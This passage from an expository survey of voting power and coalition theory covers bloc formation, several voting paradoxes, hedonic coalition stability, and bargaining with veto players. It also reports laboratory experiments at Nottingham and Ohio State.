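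Felsenthal and Machover used this method to answer Garrett and Tsebelis, who had asked why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would ever form a bloc in the EU Council of 15 members. The four countries' joint Banzhaf share would have fallen from 0.322 to 0.247. Their joint Penrose measure, however, would have risen from 0.325 to 0.356, and two internal rules would have made every partner better off:

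| Country | Alone | In the bloc, rule [4; 2,2,1,1] | In the bloc, three of four must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.133 |
| Spain | 0.093 | 0.178 | 0.133 |
| Portugal | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.133 |
| Greece | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.133 |

The partners would still have to agree on one of the rules, since Italy and Spain do better under the first and Portugal and Greece under the second. If Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed a bloc, their joint measure would rise from 0.195 to 0.198. But to avoid a loss, Germany would need a measure above 1/2 inside the bloc, the Netherlands above 1/4 and Luxembourg above zero, and no rule for three voters meets all three conditions.

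These calculations assume that the outsiders keep voting separately. In the example with six voters, the other three can also form a bloc. A proposal then passes only if both blocs support it, so each bloc is critical half the time and each member's influence is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The table gives the influence of one member of the first trio.

| | Other trio votes separately | Other trio forms a bloc |
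|---|---|---|
| Own trio votes separately | 5/16 | 1/8 |
| Own trio forms a bloc | 7/16 | 1/4 |

Each trio does better by forming a bloc, whatever the other trio does, but if both form one, all six voters have less influence than they started with.

Influence is also different from getting one's way. In *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) measure a voter's success, the probability that the result matches the voter's own vote. When everyone votes by tossing a coin, success is 1/2 plus half the Penrose measure, so the two rise and fall together, but when votes are correlated, one can rise while the other falls. In one example, three voters decide by majority. The probability that voters 1 and 3 vote yes and voter 2 votes no is 9/16, and each of the other seven combinations has probability 1/16. If voter 2 starts to copy voter 1, the chance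 that voter 1 is critical, meaning that voter 1 alone could change the outcome, falls from 3/4 to 1/4. But voter 1's success rises from 7/8 to 1, because the two of them always form a majority.

### Splitting one voter into several

If merging two voters would lower their joint share of power, a Single voter with their combined votes can gain by splitting in two. If two voters must agree and have two votes each, the game is [4; 2,2] and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/2. A voter who can pose as two people with one vote each turns the game into [4; 1,1,2], where all three must agree, and raises their share to 2/3. But in [3; 2,1,1,1], splitting the two-vote player lowers its share from 1/2 to 2/5.

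In a large game it can be very hard to work out whether splitting would increase a player's power. A player with two votes, in a game where the quota q and everyone else's weight are even, has power only if some of the other weights add up to exactly q − 2. If none do, the player is null and so are any parts it splits into. If such combinations exist and each contains k of the n − 1 other players, splitting into two single votes multiplies the player's total Shapley–Shubik index by 2(k + 1)/(n + 1). The total rises if the combinations contain more than half of the other players and falls if they contain fewer than half.

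Finding the combinations is easy when the weights are small. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, outline a method based on generating functions. For player 4 in [5; 3,2,2,1], multiply one factor for each of the other players:

(1 + x³)(1 + x²)(1 + x²) = 1 + 2x² + x³ + x⁴ + 2x⁵ + x⁷

The coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that many votes. There is one coalition with four votes, so player 4 has one swing. But the number of terms can double with each additional player if the weights are long numbers whose sums rarely coincide. Haris Aziz, Yoram Bachrach, Edith Elkind and Mike Paterson proved in 2011 that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also solve a huge class of other problems with no known fast method. This difficulty protects a voting body only in the worst case, since anyone in a small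 committee can try every possible split.

### New members can help old ones

Brams and Affuso showed that some existing members can gain power when a new member joins, even though the newcomer takes a share of the votes. They called this the paradox of new members. The three example games contain two instances of it.

| Game | Shapley–Shubik: player 1 | Players 2 and 3, each | Penrose: player 1 | Players 2 and 3, each |
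|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3,2,2] | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| [4; 3,2,2] | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| [5; 3,2,2,1] | 5/12 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

When a member with one vote joins the veto game and the quota stays at five, players 2 and 3 each see their share of the votes fall from 2/7 to 2/8. Yet each one's Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/6 to 1/4, because they can now win with the new member and without player 1. If the new member instead joins the any-two game, and the quota rises from four to five to remain a simple majority, player 1's index rises from 1/3 to 5/12 because players 2 and 3 can no longer win as a pair.

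Rescaling does not explain either result, because the Penrose measures of the members who gain also rise. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, found that average earnings in a bargaining experiment moved in the same direction as the indices in both cases.

Brams and Affuso also found real instances in the US Electoral College and the Council of the European Community. Luxembourg had been a null player in the original Council. After Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined in 1973, it had two of 58 votes, a smaller share than before, and a proposal needed 41. The four largest states had ten votes each, so together they were one vote short and Luxembourg could supply it. The enlargement also changed the old members' weights, so this is not a pure case of adding members.

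Changing the weights alone can have a similar effect. In [4; 4,2,1], player 2 has two votes but no power, because player 1 alone decides the outcome. If the seven votes are redistributed to give [4; 3,1,3], player 2 loses a vote, but its index rises from zero to 1/3 because any two players can now win. Fischer and Schotter prove that such a redistribution is possible in any voting body with enough members, and in their simulations up to 30% of redistributions had this effect. The gain has to come from changes among the other players. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that if player 2 gives votes to one colleague and nothing else changes, its chance of being critical cannot rise, whatever the probabilities of the different votes.

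### Quarrels

Marc Kilgour introduced quarrels into voting games in 1974. If players 2 and 3 of the veto game refuse to belong to the same coalition, {1,2,3} can no longer form, and the only winning coalitions left are {1,2} and {1,3}. Player 1 is now critical twice instead of three times, while players 2 and 3 are still critical once each. Total swings fall from five to four, which raises the Banzhaf shares of players 2 and 3 from 1/5 to 1/4 each.

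Brams concluded in 1975 that two such players have an incentive to quarrel. The political philosopher Brian Barry called this "manifestly absurd" in 1980 and took it as a reason to reject the indices. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, reply that a player's share of power can rise without the player gaining any power. The quarrel harms player 1 but does not give players 2 and 3 any more power, so it would attract them only if they cared about their power relative to player 1's.

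Rescaling produces the paradox when swings are counted in the usual way. But that count is incomplete here because the quarrel violates a basic condition of simple games. The coalition {1,2} wins, but adding player 3 makes it lose. If players 1 and 3 vote yes, player 2 can defeat the proposal by also voting yes. If this counts as influence, player 2 is critical for two of the four ways the others can vote, and its Penrose measure doubles from 1/4 to 1/2 without any rescaling.

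Laruelle and Valenciano had tried to repair the model by making one player's vote count as the opposite of the other's, and they reported that the paradox never occurred. Abizadeh and Vetta found that this version also lets extra support defeat a proposal. If player 1 quarrels with player 2 in the veto game, player 2's Penrose measure again rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Laruelle and Valenciano had missed such cases because they counted voters as critical only when they were on the winning side. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that no measure of power can avoid the paradox under a model of quarrels that lets extra support defeat a proposal, so the paradox is a fault of the model and is no reason to reject the measure.

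Another defect of the original model is that a quarrel affects only yes votes. Players 2 and 3 can no longer support a proposal together, but they can still block one together. Abizadeh and Vetta note that such a quarrel can reduce a player's power to pass proposals while increasing its power to stop them.

Their own model, the weak quarrel, applies to both sides of a vote:

- If both quarrellers vote yes, the proposal passes only if it would have passed with just one of them in favour.
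- If both vote no, the proposal fails only if it would have failed with just one of them against.

In the veto game, a weak quarrel between players 2 and 3 leaves {1,2,3} winning, since player 1 needs only one of them. Before the quarrel, players 2 and 3 could block player 1 only by both voting no. The quarrel rules this out, so player 1 becomes a dictator. The Penrose measures of players 2 and 3 each fall from 1/4 to zero, and their Shapley–Shubik shares from 1/6 to zero.

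If players 1 and 2 quarrel instead, they can no longer win as a pair, and player 1 can win only with player 3. Player 2 becomes a null player, player 1's Penrose measure falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and player 3's rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that in every simple game, a weak quarrel raises neither quarreller's Penrose measure nor Shapley–Shubik index, although it can benefit another player, as it does player 3 here.

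## Coalitions that no member wants to leave, 1979 onward

Players choose whom to work with when they form a bloc or quarrel with a partner. Most research after 1944 focused on how players would divide their gains and dealt with this choice only indirectly. In *On Coalition Formation* (1979), Shenoy took as given what each player would receive in every possible grouping of the players and asked which grouping would last.

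Such a grouping is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one coalition. In the partition {1,2},{3},{4}, for example, players 1 and 2 work together and players 3 and 4 are each alone. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, studied people who care about who else is in their coalition as well as what they consume. Later researchers simplified this into the hedonic game, in which each player ranks the coalitions they could belong to and does not care how everyone else is grouped.

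A partition can be stable in several senses:

- It is in the core if no set of players could form a new coalition that all of them prefer to their present ones.
- It is in the strict core if no set of players could form a new coalition that benefits at least one of them and harms none of them.
- It is Nash stable if no single player would rather be alone or join another coalition in the partition, even against the wishes of its members.

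### From winning coalitions to rankings

A simple game produces such rankings once there is a rule for sharing the prize. Suppose that players share by the Aumann–Drèze rule, so that a losing coalition gets nothing and a winning one divides one unit by the Shapley–Shubik index of its members alone. In the four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1], the members of each winning coalition receive:

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
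|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| {1,3} | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | – |
| {1,2,3} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | – |
| {1,2,4} | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| {1,3,4} | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 0 |
| {2,3,4} | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The partition {1,2},{3},{4} is in the core. Every winning coalition contains player 1 or player 2, who each get a half in {1,2}. Player 2 cannot get more than a half in any coalition, and player 1 can do so only in {1,2,3}, where player 2 would get less than a half.

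The partition is not in the strict core, because player 3 can replace player 2. Player 3's share rises from zero to a half, and player 1 gets a half either way. Player 2 can then replace player 3 in the same way, and no partition in this game is in the strict core.

The partition is not Nash stable either, since player 3 would rather join players 1 and 2 for a share of 1/6 than stay outside. The only Nash stable partition is the one with all four players together, because everyone gets something and would get nothing by leaving alone. But players 1 and 2 would both gain by leaving together, so the full coalition is not in the core. Nash stability does not rule out such joint moves because it is defined only by moves that one player makes alone.

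### The lightest winning coalition

The strict core assumes that player 1 would drop a partner for no gain. In *Stable Governments and the Semistrict Core*, Dimitrov and Haake (2006) propose a test stricter than the core's but weaker than the strict core's. A new coalition forms only if none of its members lose and, among the members leaving each old coalition, at least one gains. Player 1 would be the only one leaving {1,2} and would gain nothing, so the swap does not happen and the partition {1,2},{3},{4} is in the semistrict core.

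To apply the idea to governments, Dimitrov and Haake give each party a weight, such as its number of seats. A party's share in a winning coalition is proportional to its weight multiplied by its power index in that coalition. In a minimal winning coalition every member is equally necessary, so the shares depend only on the weights, as in Gamson's theory.

Their theorem requires that no member of a minimal winning coalition would get a larger share if others joined. The semistrict core then consists of the partitions whose winning coalition is a minimal winning coalition with the least total weight, possibly with extra members who contribute nothing and receive nothing. If the weights are seats, the theory predicts a government with as few seats as possible.

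When members split the payoff in proportion to their weights, the proof extends Gamson's argument that the lightest winning coalition will form. In a proper game, any rival winning coalition needs at least one member of the lightest one, and that member would not gain by moving. If a heavier coalition has already formed, the lightest one can replace it, because its members who were in the heavier coalition get a larger share and the rest previously had nothing.

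Dimitrov and Haake call this a formal proof of Riker's size principle in a more general setting. However, their model fixes the sharing rule, whereas Riker let players negotiate any division. The model also leaves out policy, although one can represent parties' dislike of each other by deleting the coalitions they refuse to form.

The theorem does not cover [5; 3,2,2,1] with the shares in the table, because player 1's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when player 3 joins {1,2}. Shenoy called this the paradox of smaller coalitions. Player 1 gets less if players 1 and 2 expel player 3, even though fewer players then share the prize. He proved that every proper game without the paradox has a partition in the core. The four-player game also has a partition in the core, despite the paradox.

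Shenoy saw the paradox as a flaw in the sharing rule. The rule treats outsiders as absent, so after expelling player 3, player 1 can no longer threaten to switch to player 3. He suggested instead dividing the prize in proportion to the members' indices in the full game, which removes the paradox and completely changes the prediction.

| How members share the prize | Winning coalitions that are stable in the core sense |
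|---|---|
| By their power within the coalition | {1,2} and {1,3}, each with or without player 4 |
| In proportion to their votes | {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3,4} |
| In proportion to their power in the full game | {2,3,4} |

All three minimal winning coalitions have exactly five votes, so sharing by votes gives a player the same share in each one it joins. Under Shenoy's alternative, player 2 gets 3/7 with players 3 and 4 but only 3/8 with player 1, and player 1, the strongest, stays outside. Predicting which coalition lasts therefore also involves predicting how its members share.

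### Larger coalitions when someone has a veto

A veto can make the largest coalition the most stable one. In the veto game [5; 3,2,2], player 1 gets 2/3 when all three players work together but only 1/2 with a single partner. Player 2 would prefer to exclude player 3 and raise its share from 1/6 to 1/2, but player 1 would refuse.

In *Stable Coalition Structures in Simple Games with Veto Control*, Çiftçi and Dimitrov (2006) prove that, in a game with a veto player, a partition is in the strict core whenever its winning coalition contains every minimal winning coalition. The result holds for both the Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose measure.

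A member's share under the Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that they are the pivot when the members line up in a random order. A veto player is the pivot exactly when they and the members ahead of them can win, because no group can win without them. Adding another member to the line never undoes this, so a veto player's share cannot fall as the coalition grows. It rises whenever the new member makes another minimal winning coalition possible.

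Suppose some players want to leave a coalition that contains every minimal winning coalition. Their new coalition must win for anyone to gain, so it includes the veto player. If it lacks a member of some minimal winning coalition, the veto player would get a smaller share and refuses. Otherwise, it differs from the old coalition only in its null players, and nobody's share changes.

In the veto game the full coalition is the only member of the strict core, because player 3 can replace player 2 in {1,2} without making player 1 worse off. Çiftçi and Dimitrov show that the same holds in every game where the players without a veto are interchangeable and the veto players cannot win by themselves.

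This result is the opposite of Riker's prediction because of the sharing rule. If players 1 and 2 expelled player 3 and split the unit 3/4 to 1/4, both would do better than in the full coalition. They could make this bargain under Riker's argument, but the hedonic game fixes their shares at a half each. Owen's value, which still includes player 3 as an alternative partner for player 1, gives exactly 3/4 and 1/4. The theorem therefore depends on the feature of the sharing rule that Shenoy considered a flaw.

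Small coalitions can also be in the strict core. Çiftçi and Dimitrov give a game with the minimal winning coalitions {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The Bundestag elected in 2025 has the same structure if the other parties rule out only the AfD as a partner. The CDU/CSU is then player 1, the SPD is player 2, and the Greens and the Left are players 3 and 4.

| Coalition | CDU/CSU | SPD | Greens | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
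| CDU/CSU, SPD | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| CDU/CSU, Greens, Left | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The four-party coalition is in the strict core, as the theorem requires, but so is the CDU/CSU and SPD government that formed. The CDU/CSU would gain by bringing in the other two parties, but the SPD would refuse because it would lose half its share. Replacing the SPD with the Greens and the Left would leave the CDU/CSU with only a third.

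Çiftçi and Dimitrov expect that parties' refusals will often create veto players, as they did in this Bundestag. But the parties did not form the large coalition that would be stable according to the theorem.

### One strong player against several weak ones

Adding {1,4} to the winning coalitions of [5; 3,2,2,1] gives Airiau's example, which has the weights [3; 2,1,1,1]. It is an apex game, in which one strong player can win with any single partner, and the weak players can win without the strong one only if they all unite. With the prize shared by power within the coalition, it has no partition in the core:

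- When players 2, 3 and 4 share the prize equally, player 2 can get a half instead of a third by joining player 1.
- When players 1 and 2 have a half each, player 1 can get 2/3 by joining players 3 and 4, who each get 1/6 instead of nothing.
- When players 1, 3 and 4 are together, players 3 and 4 can double their shares to a third by joining player 2.

The full coalition fails as well, because players 2, 3 and 4 have only 1/6 each in it. Shenoy's fallback for such cases is the set of partitions among which the players can keep moving forever. In this game, that set contains all ten partitions with a winning coalition of two or three members. It excludes the full coalition, because the players never return to it once they have left.

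*Coalition Formation in General Apex Games Under Monotonic Power Indices* (Karos, 2013) proves that the core is empty in every apex game with at least three weak players if members rank coalitions by either the Shapley–Shubik or the Banzhaf index. If they rank coalitions by the Penrose measure, however, the full coalition is in the core. With four players, the apex player's measure in the full coalition is 3/4, and no other coalition gives it a higher one. Each weak player's measure is 1/4, the same as in a coalition of only the three weak players. The four measures in the full coalition add up to 1.5, so they describe influence over decisions rather than shares of a prize.

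Karos also allows the strong side to consist of several people. Suppose the strong side needs only one of m weak players to win, while the weak players can win without it only if all m unite. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a stable coalition exists if and only if the only weak player in a coalition with all the strong players gets at most 1/m. Apart from null players, the stable coalition then consists of all the weak players.

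With one strong player and three weak ones, that share is 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 a weak player gets in an alliance of the three weak players. But if the strong side consists of two people who must both agree, a weak player who joins them has to split the total three ways and also gets only 1/3. The alliance of weak players is now stable, because none of them can get more by joining the strong side.

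Stability is also easier to achieve when the strong side needs many partners. Karos gives the example of a parliament of 120 members, which needs 61 votes to pass a law that the constitutional court accepts and 81 to override the court by amending the constitution. Every winning coalition therefore includes more than half of parliament. The one that gives its parliamentary members the most power is stable, because any rival coalition must include at least one of those members, who would not gain by moving.

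### Players who look several moves ahead

In the core, players compare their present coalition with the next one without considering what might follow. Abe (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Externalities*, assumes instead that players anticipate later moves. A group moves if all its members prefer the partition they expect at the end of a chain of moves to the current one. A farsighted stable set is von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set with such chains in place of single moves. No chain leads from one partition in the set to another, and at least one chain leads into the set from each partition outside it.

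In Abe's model, a player's power also depends on how the outsiders group themselves. Each coalition counts as one player, and its members split its Shapley–Shubik index equally. Suppose four people have one vote each and need three to win. The coalition {1,2} has an index of 2/3 if players 3 and 4 stay apart, but only 1/2 if they unite.

Equal splitting stops the cycle in the apex game [3; 2,1,1,1]. Player 1 gets half the payoff with one partner but only a third with two, so it has no reason to replace player 2 with players 3 and 4. If outsiders stay as they are, the core of Abe's game therefore contains every partition in which player 1 has exactly one partner.

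If players look ahead, one more partition becomes stable, in which all four stay separate and get 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Short-sighted weak players would unite to get a third each. But player 1 could then win one of them over by offering it half, leaving the other two with nothing. Weak players who foresee being left with nothing would not unite. For apex games with five or more players, Abe finds that the same construction does not give a farsighted stable set.

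In a simple majority vote among identical players, foresight favours small coalitions. Abe proves that the partitions containing a coalition just large enough for a majority form a farsighted stable set. With five players, these are the partitions that contain a coalition of three.

The result can also depend on what deserted partners do. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, test the stability of a partition under different assumptions about the players left behind. In the four-player apex game, player 2 might leave {2,3,4} to join player 1, with the two dividing the prize by Owen's value. If players 3 and 4 stay together, player 2 gets a half and gains by leaving. If they split up, player 1 could partner with either of them instead, and player 2 gets only a third, the same as in {2,3,4}. The alliance of weak players is therefore stable only if the remaining two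 would split up when one member left.

### Several winning coalitions at once

The hedonic games above allow only one winning coalition at a time. In computer science, players are often programs or machines that pool resources, and several teams can each complete a task, as in Bachrach and colleagues' example of the two pairs. In *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games*, Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Jennings let every winning coalition in a partition earn one unit, which its members can divide as they like. An outcome is a partition and a division of each coalition's earnings. It is stable if the members of every possible winning coalition, formed or not, receive at least one unit between them.

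If the quota is more than half the total weight, only one coalition can win at a time, so stability again requires a veto player. With a lower quota, a game can be stable without one. The game [4; 3,2,2,1] has no veto player, but players 1 and 4 can form one coalition and players 2 and 3 another, each with exactly four votes. Giving each player a quarter of a unit per vote is then stable, because any winning coalition has at least four votes and so receives at least one unit. The same method works whenever the players can split into coalitions that each have a total weight equal to the quota.

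Lowering the quota further can destroy stability again. In [3; 3,2,2,1] at most two teams can win, so the players earn at most two units. Player 1 can win alone and needs one unit to stay. This leaves at most one unit for players 2, 3 and 4, but any two of them can win together, so the three need at least 1.5 units in total.

When only one coalition can win at a time, it is easy to check whether a stable outcome exists. One exists exactly when some player has a veto, which can be tested by removing each player in turn and checking whether the others can still reach the quota. Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard when several coalitions can win at once.

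The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about stability. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers that adds up to 2K, with no number above K, can be split into two parts with equal sums. The proof uses the numbers as voting weights and sets the quota at K. If an equal split exists, the two parts form two coalitions that each exactly meet the quota, so a stable outcome exists. If not, at most one coalition can win at a time, and no player has a veto because the other players always have at least K votes between them, so no outcome is stable. A fast way to test whether a stable outcome exists would therefore also be a fast way to test for equal splits.

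It is hard to check whether even one proposed outcome is stable. A single winning coalition that receives less than one unit proves the outcome unstable, but there may be exponentially many coalitions to search. Chalkiadakis and colleagues show that the check is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem where a "no" answer has a short proof of this kind.

The check becomes practical when the weights are small whole numbers. For each possible total weight, a program finds the coalition whose members receive the least in total, adding one player at a time and reusing earlier results. The outcome is unstable if any coalition that meets the quota receives less than one unit. A related method tests whether a given partition has any stable division of its earnings. But finding a stable outcome when no partition is given may require repeating this test for every partition, and ten players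 can be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

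## Bargaining inside committees with and without a veto, 1989 onward

Hedonic games fix in advance how the members of a coalition share its gains, and many of their predictions follow from that choice. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), David Baron and John Ferejohn instead specified a bargaining procedure and derived the shares from it. Their players cannot make binding agreements before the vote. A division takes effect as soon as a winning coalition approves it, so the vote is the only commitment.

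### A random proposer and a vote

The procedure has four steps:

1. A lottery picks one member as proposer, and every member is equally likely to be picked.
2. The proposer suggests a complete division of the prize.
3. All members vote on it, with no amendments. If the supporters form a winning coalition, the division takes effect and bargaining ends.
4. Otherwise, the lottery picks a new proposer, possibly the same member again, and the process repeats.

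Suppose the members of the any-two game [4; 3,2,2] have 120 points to divide. Before the lottery their positions are identical, so each expects 40 points on average if the talks start again. A member who cares only about points will therefore accept any offer of at least 40 and refuse anything less. The proposer needs one more vote, so it offers 40 points to one colleague, chosen at random, and keeps 80. The third member gets nothing.

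These strategies are consistent with the expected 40 points. A member gets 80 points as proposer a third of the time, 40 as the chosen partner a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 40.

The core of this game is empty because the excluded player can always make a counter-offer. In Baron and Ferejohn's procedure, that player cannot make one before the vote, and a proposal that passes is final. The game has many other equilibria if members reward or punish one another for past offers, so the 80–40 split also depends on the assumption that they don't.

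### A veto player with time to wait

In *Voting and Vetoing* (1996), Eyal Winter proved that when one committee member has a veto, the others get nothing in any equilibrium.

The veto game [5; 3,2,2] shows how this happens. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, solve it backwards from the last round, with 120 points to divide and a limit of 20 rounds, after which everyone gets nothing. They assume that members accept when indifferent and that offers must be in whole points.

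In round 20, refusing the proposal leaves everyone with zero, so the proposer keeps all 120 points. Each player is equally likely to propose, so each expects 40 points.

In round 19, if player 1, who has the veto, proposes, it can win the vote of player 2 or player 3 by offering 40 points, and keep 80. If player 2 or 3 proposes, it has to offer 40 points to player 1. Player 1 therefore expects ⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 40 = 53.3 points. Players 2 and 3 each get 80 a third of the time and 40 a sixth of the time, an average of 33.3.

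In round 18, player 1 will accept nothing below 54 points, while players 2 and 3 will accept 34. Player 1 now expects ⅓ × 86 + ⅔ × 54 = 64.7. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds remaining | Player 1 expects | Players 2 and 3 each expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 64.7 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 104.7 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 118.0 | 1.0 |

Apart from rounding, each extra round reduces the joint share of players 2 and 3 by a sixth. When one of them proposes, that player offers player 1 exactly what player 1 would expect from waiting, so the pair loses nothing. Player 1 proposes a third of the time, giving one of them half of the pair's joint share and keeping the other half. The pair therefore loses one-third of one-half, or a sixth, on average. With enough rounds, the pair's joint share shrinks to almost nothing.

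### Deadlines, costly delay and more members

The table also shows why Winter recommends a deadline. If the committee has only three rounds, the veto player expects 65 points instead of 118, because waiting is less useful when time is short.

A cost of delay has a similar effect even without a deadline. Suppose that after each refusal, only a fraction δ of the prize remains. Let v be the veto player's expected share of the prize and w the share of each of the other two, so that v + 2w = 1. Then

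v = ⅓(1 − δw) + ⅔δv, which gives v = (2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ).

If each refusal destroys half the prize, the veto player expects a 43% share, not much more than a third. If each refusal destroys 5%, the expected share is 84%, and it approaches 100% as the loss approaches zero.

Winter's other remedy is to add members without a veto. Suppose there are ten of them rather than two, and the veto player needs five of their votes. The veto player now proposes only one time in 11 and must still give points to half of the others when proposing, so each extra round reduces their joint share by only 1/22. With 20 rounds, the veto player expects about 75 of the 120 points. But without a deadline or a penalty for delay, adding members does not help those without a veto, because their joint share still shrinks to zero.

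### The three example games in the laboratory

Drouvelis and colleagues recruited 160 students at the University of Nottingham to play the veto game, the any-two game and the four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1] for money. They ran four sessions of each game. Every student played ten times, with new partners and often a new role each time, for 480 games in all. In each round, each member of a group entered a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. Players could not talk to each other. Groups lost no points by waiting, but a group that failed to agree within 20 rounds would get nothing.

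In the four-player game, the backward calculation gives minimum acceptable offers of 45 points for player 1, 31 each for players 2 and 3, and 15 for player 4. Player 1 therefore offers 31 points to player 2 or 3 and keeps 89. When player 2 proposes, it offers 45 points to player 1, because winning the votes of players 3 and 4 together would take 46. Player 4 offers 31 points each to players 2 and 3 and keeps 58.

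The table compares the predictions and the average earnings in points with the power indices, converted to shares of 120.

| Game and player | Bargaining model | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Earned, all ten games | Earned, last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto game: 1 | 118.0 | 80 | 72 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| Veto game: 2 and 3, each | 1.0 | 20 | 24 | 25.2 | 20.6 |
| Any-two game: 1 | 40.0 | 40 | 40 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
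| Any-two game: 2 and 3, each | 40.0 | 40 | 40 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Four-player game: 1 | 44.8 | 50 | 50 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Four-player game: 2 and 3, each | 30.4 | 30 | 30 | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| Four-player game: 4 | 14.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

Every difference the model predicted was in the right direction. Player 1's extra vote was worth almost nothing in the any-two game. Adding player 4 to the veto game raised the average earnings of players 2 and 3 from 25.2 to 29.8 points, and moving from the any-two game to the four-player game raised player 1's average from 41.4 to 52.8. Both increases are statistically significant, and they are the two cases of the paradox of new members that Brams and Affuso had derived from power indices.

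The two gains had different causes. Over all ten games, a veto player who agreed with a single partner kept about 77 points on average. After player 4 joined, player 1 kept only about 66 in the same kind of coalition, because players 2 and 3 could now win without player 1. They seldom did, but the possibility got them better terms.

Player 1 earned more in the four-player game than in the any-two game, mostly because it was left out less often. It belonged to 63% of the minimal winning coalitions in the any-two game and 85% in the four-player game. Its earnings in such coalitions hardly changed, from 64 points to 66. Adding player 4 therefore helped player 1, even though neither is useful to the other as a coalition partner.

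The students also learned to exclude other members. The share of groups that formed a minimal winning coalition and gave nothing to anyone else rose from 35% in the first game to 90% in the tenth, while the share that divided the prize equally among all members fell from 35% to 4%. This supports Riker's size principle under his assumptions of a fixed prize, transferable shares and votes that everyone can count.

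The students usually agreed quickly. Of all the games, 62% ended in the first round and none reached the deadline. The veto game took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 1.4 for the any-two game, and was the only game in which bargaining took longer as the students gained experience.

### Committees where delay costs money

John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter tested the effect of a veto when waiting is costly. Sung (2007) describes the design in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*. Groups of three students at Ohio State University divided $30. In half of the groups, any two members could win, and in the other half, one member had a veto for the whole session. Each refusal reduced the money by either 5% or 50%. The first sessions had 126 students, 57 of whom returned for a second one.

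| Group | Veto player's predicted share | Share, first session | Share, second session | Average rounds, first session | Average rounds, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, 5% cost | 84% | 54% | 53% | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| No veto, 5% cost | – | – | – | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| Veto, 50% cost | 43% | 47% | 51% | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| No veto, 50% cost | – | – | – | 1.15 | 1.08 |

The predicted shares are the solutions to the equations for v and w. Sung's paper gives 91.3% and 60%, but these figures do not solve its own equations.

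With a veto player, the students took longer to agree when delay costs were low, but not much longer when they were high. The model does not predict this delay, because in equilibrium the first proposal always passes. The veto player also took a much smaller share than predicted when delay costs were low, and a slightly larger one when they were high. The model predicted that higher delay costs would almost halve the veto player's share, but it fell by only seven percentage points in the first session and two in the second.

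Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) found in *Veto power in committees* that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players. When delay cost little, inexperienced veto players were less likely to accept a given share than members of committees with no veto player, while the non-veto members of their own committees were more likely to accept it.

The two members without a veto tried to support each other. Sung found that, in their first session with a 5% cost, they were more likely to accept a given share from each other than from the veto player. This helped them little, because they could not pass a proposal without the veto player. Students who returned for another session no longer favored each other in this way.

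Sung also tested a game in which two members had five votes each and the third had one. Any two members could win, and delay had no cost. The member with one vote earned 33% of the money in the first session and 36% in the second, as expected when all three players are in identical positions. Bargaining took no longer than in groups where everyone had one vote, so the delay in the veto games came from the veto rather than from unequal votes.

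### Why veto players took less than they could

The immediate reason is that their partners refused small offers. In the Nottingham veto game, the model predicts that players 2 and 3 will accept two points in the first round, but they accepted only 67% of 40-point offers over the whole session, and only eight of 19 in the last four games. In those last games, veto players who made the offer themselves and agreed with a single partner had to give up about 37 points. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, found the same resistance without a veto. Partners held out for a share that seemed natural to them rather than accept the small share they could expect from further bargaining.

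Fairness is part of the explanation, but only in a limited form. The students readily voted for divisions that gave a third person nothing, and did so more often as they gained experience. They objected mainly to unequal treatment within their own coalition. A simple dislike of earning less than others cannot explain this. Drouvelis and colleagues point out that in the any-two game, such a dislike would lead to more unequal divisions than the standard model predicts, because a player who dislikes being behind has more to fear from being left out next time. Minimal winning coalitions in that game instead divided the points almost equally, and in the last four games about half of them divided the points exactly equally.

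Learning also explains some of the shortfall. Veto players earned more as the session went on in all eight separate pools from which the Nottingham groups were drawn. But their earnings had stopped rising by the last four games, when they were still almost 40 points below the prediction. In the Ohio experiment with a 5% cost, the veto player's average share did not rise in the second session.

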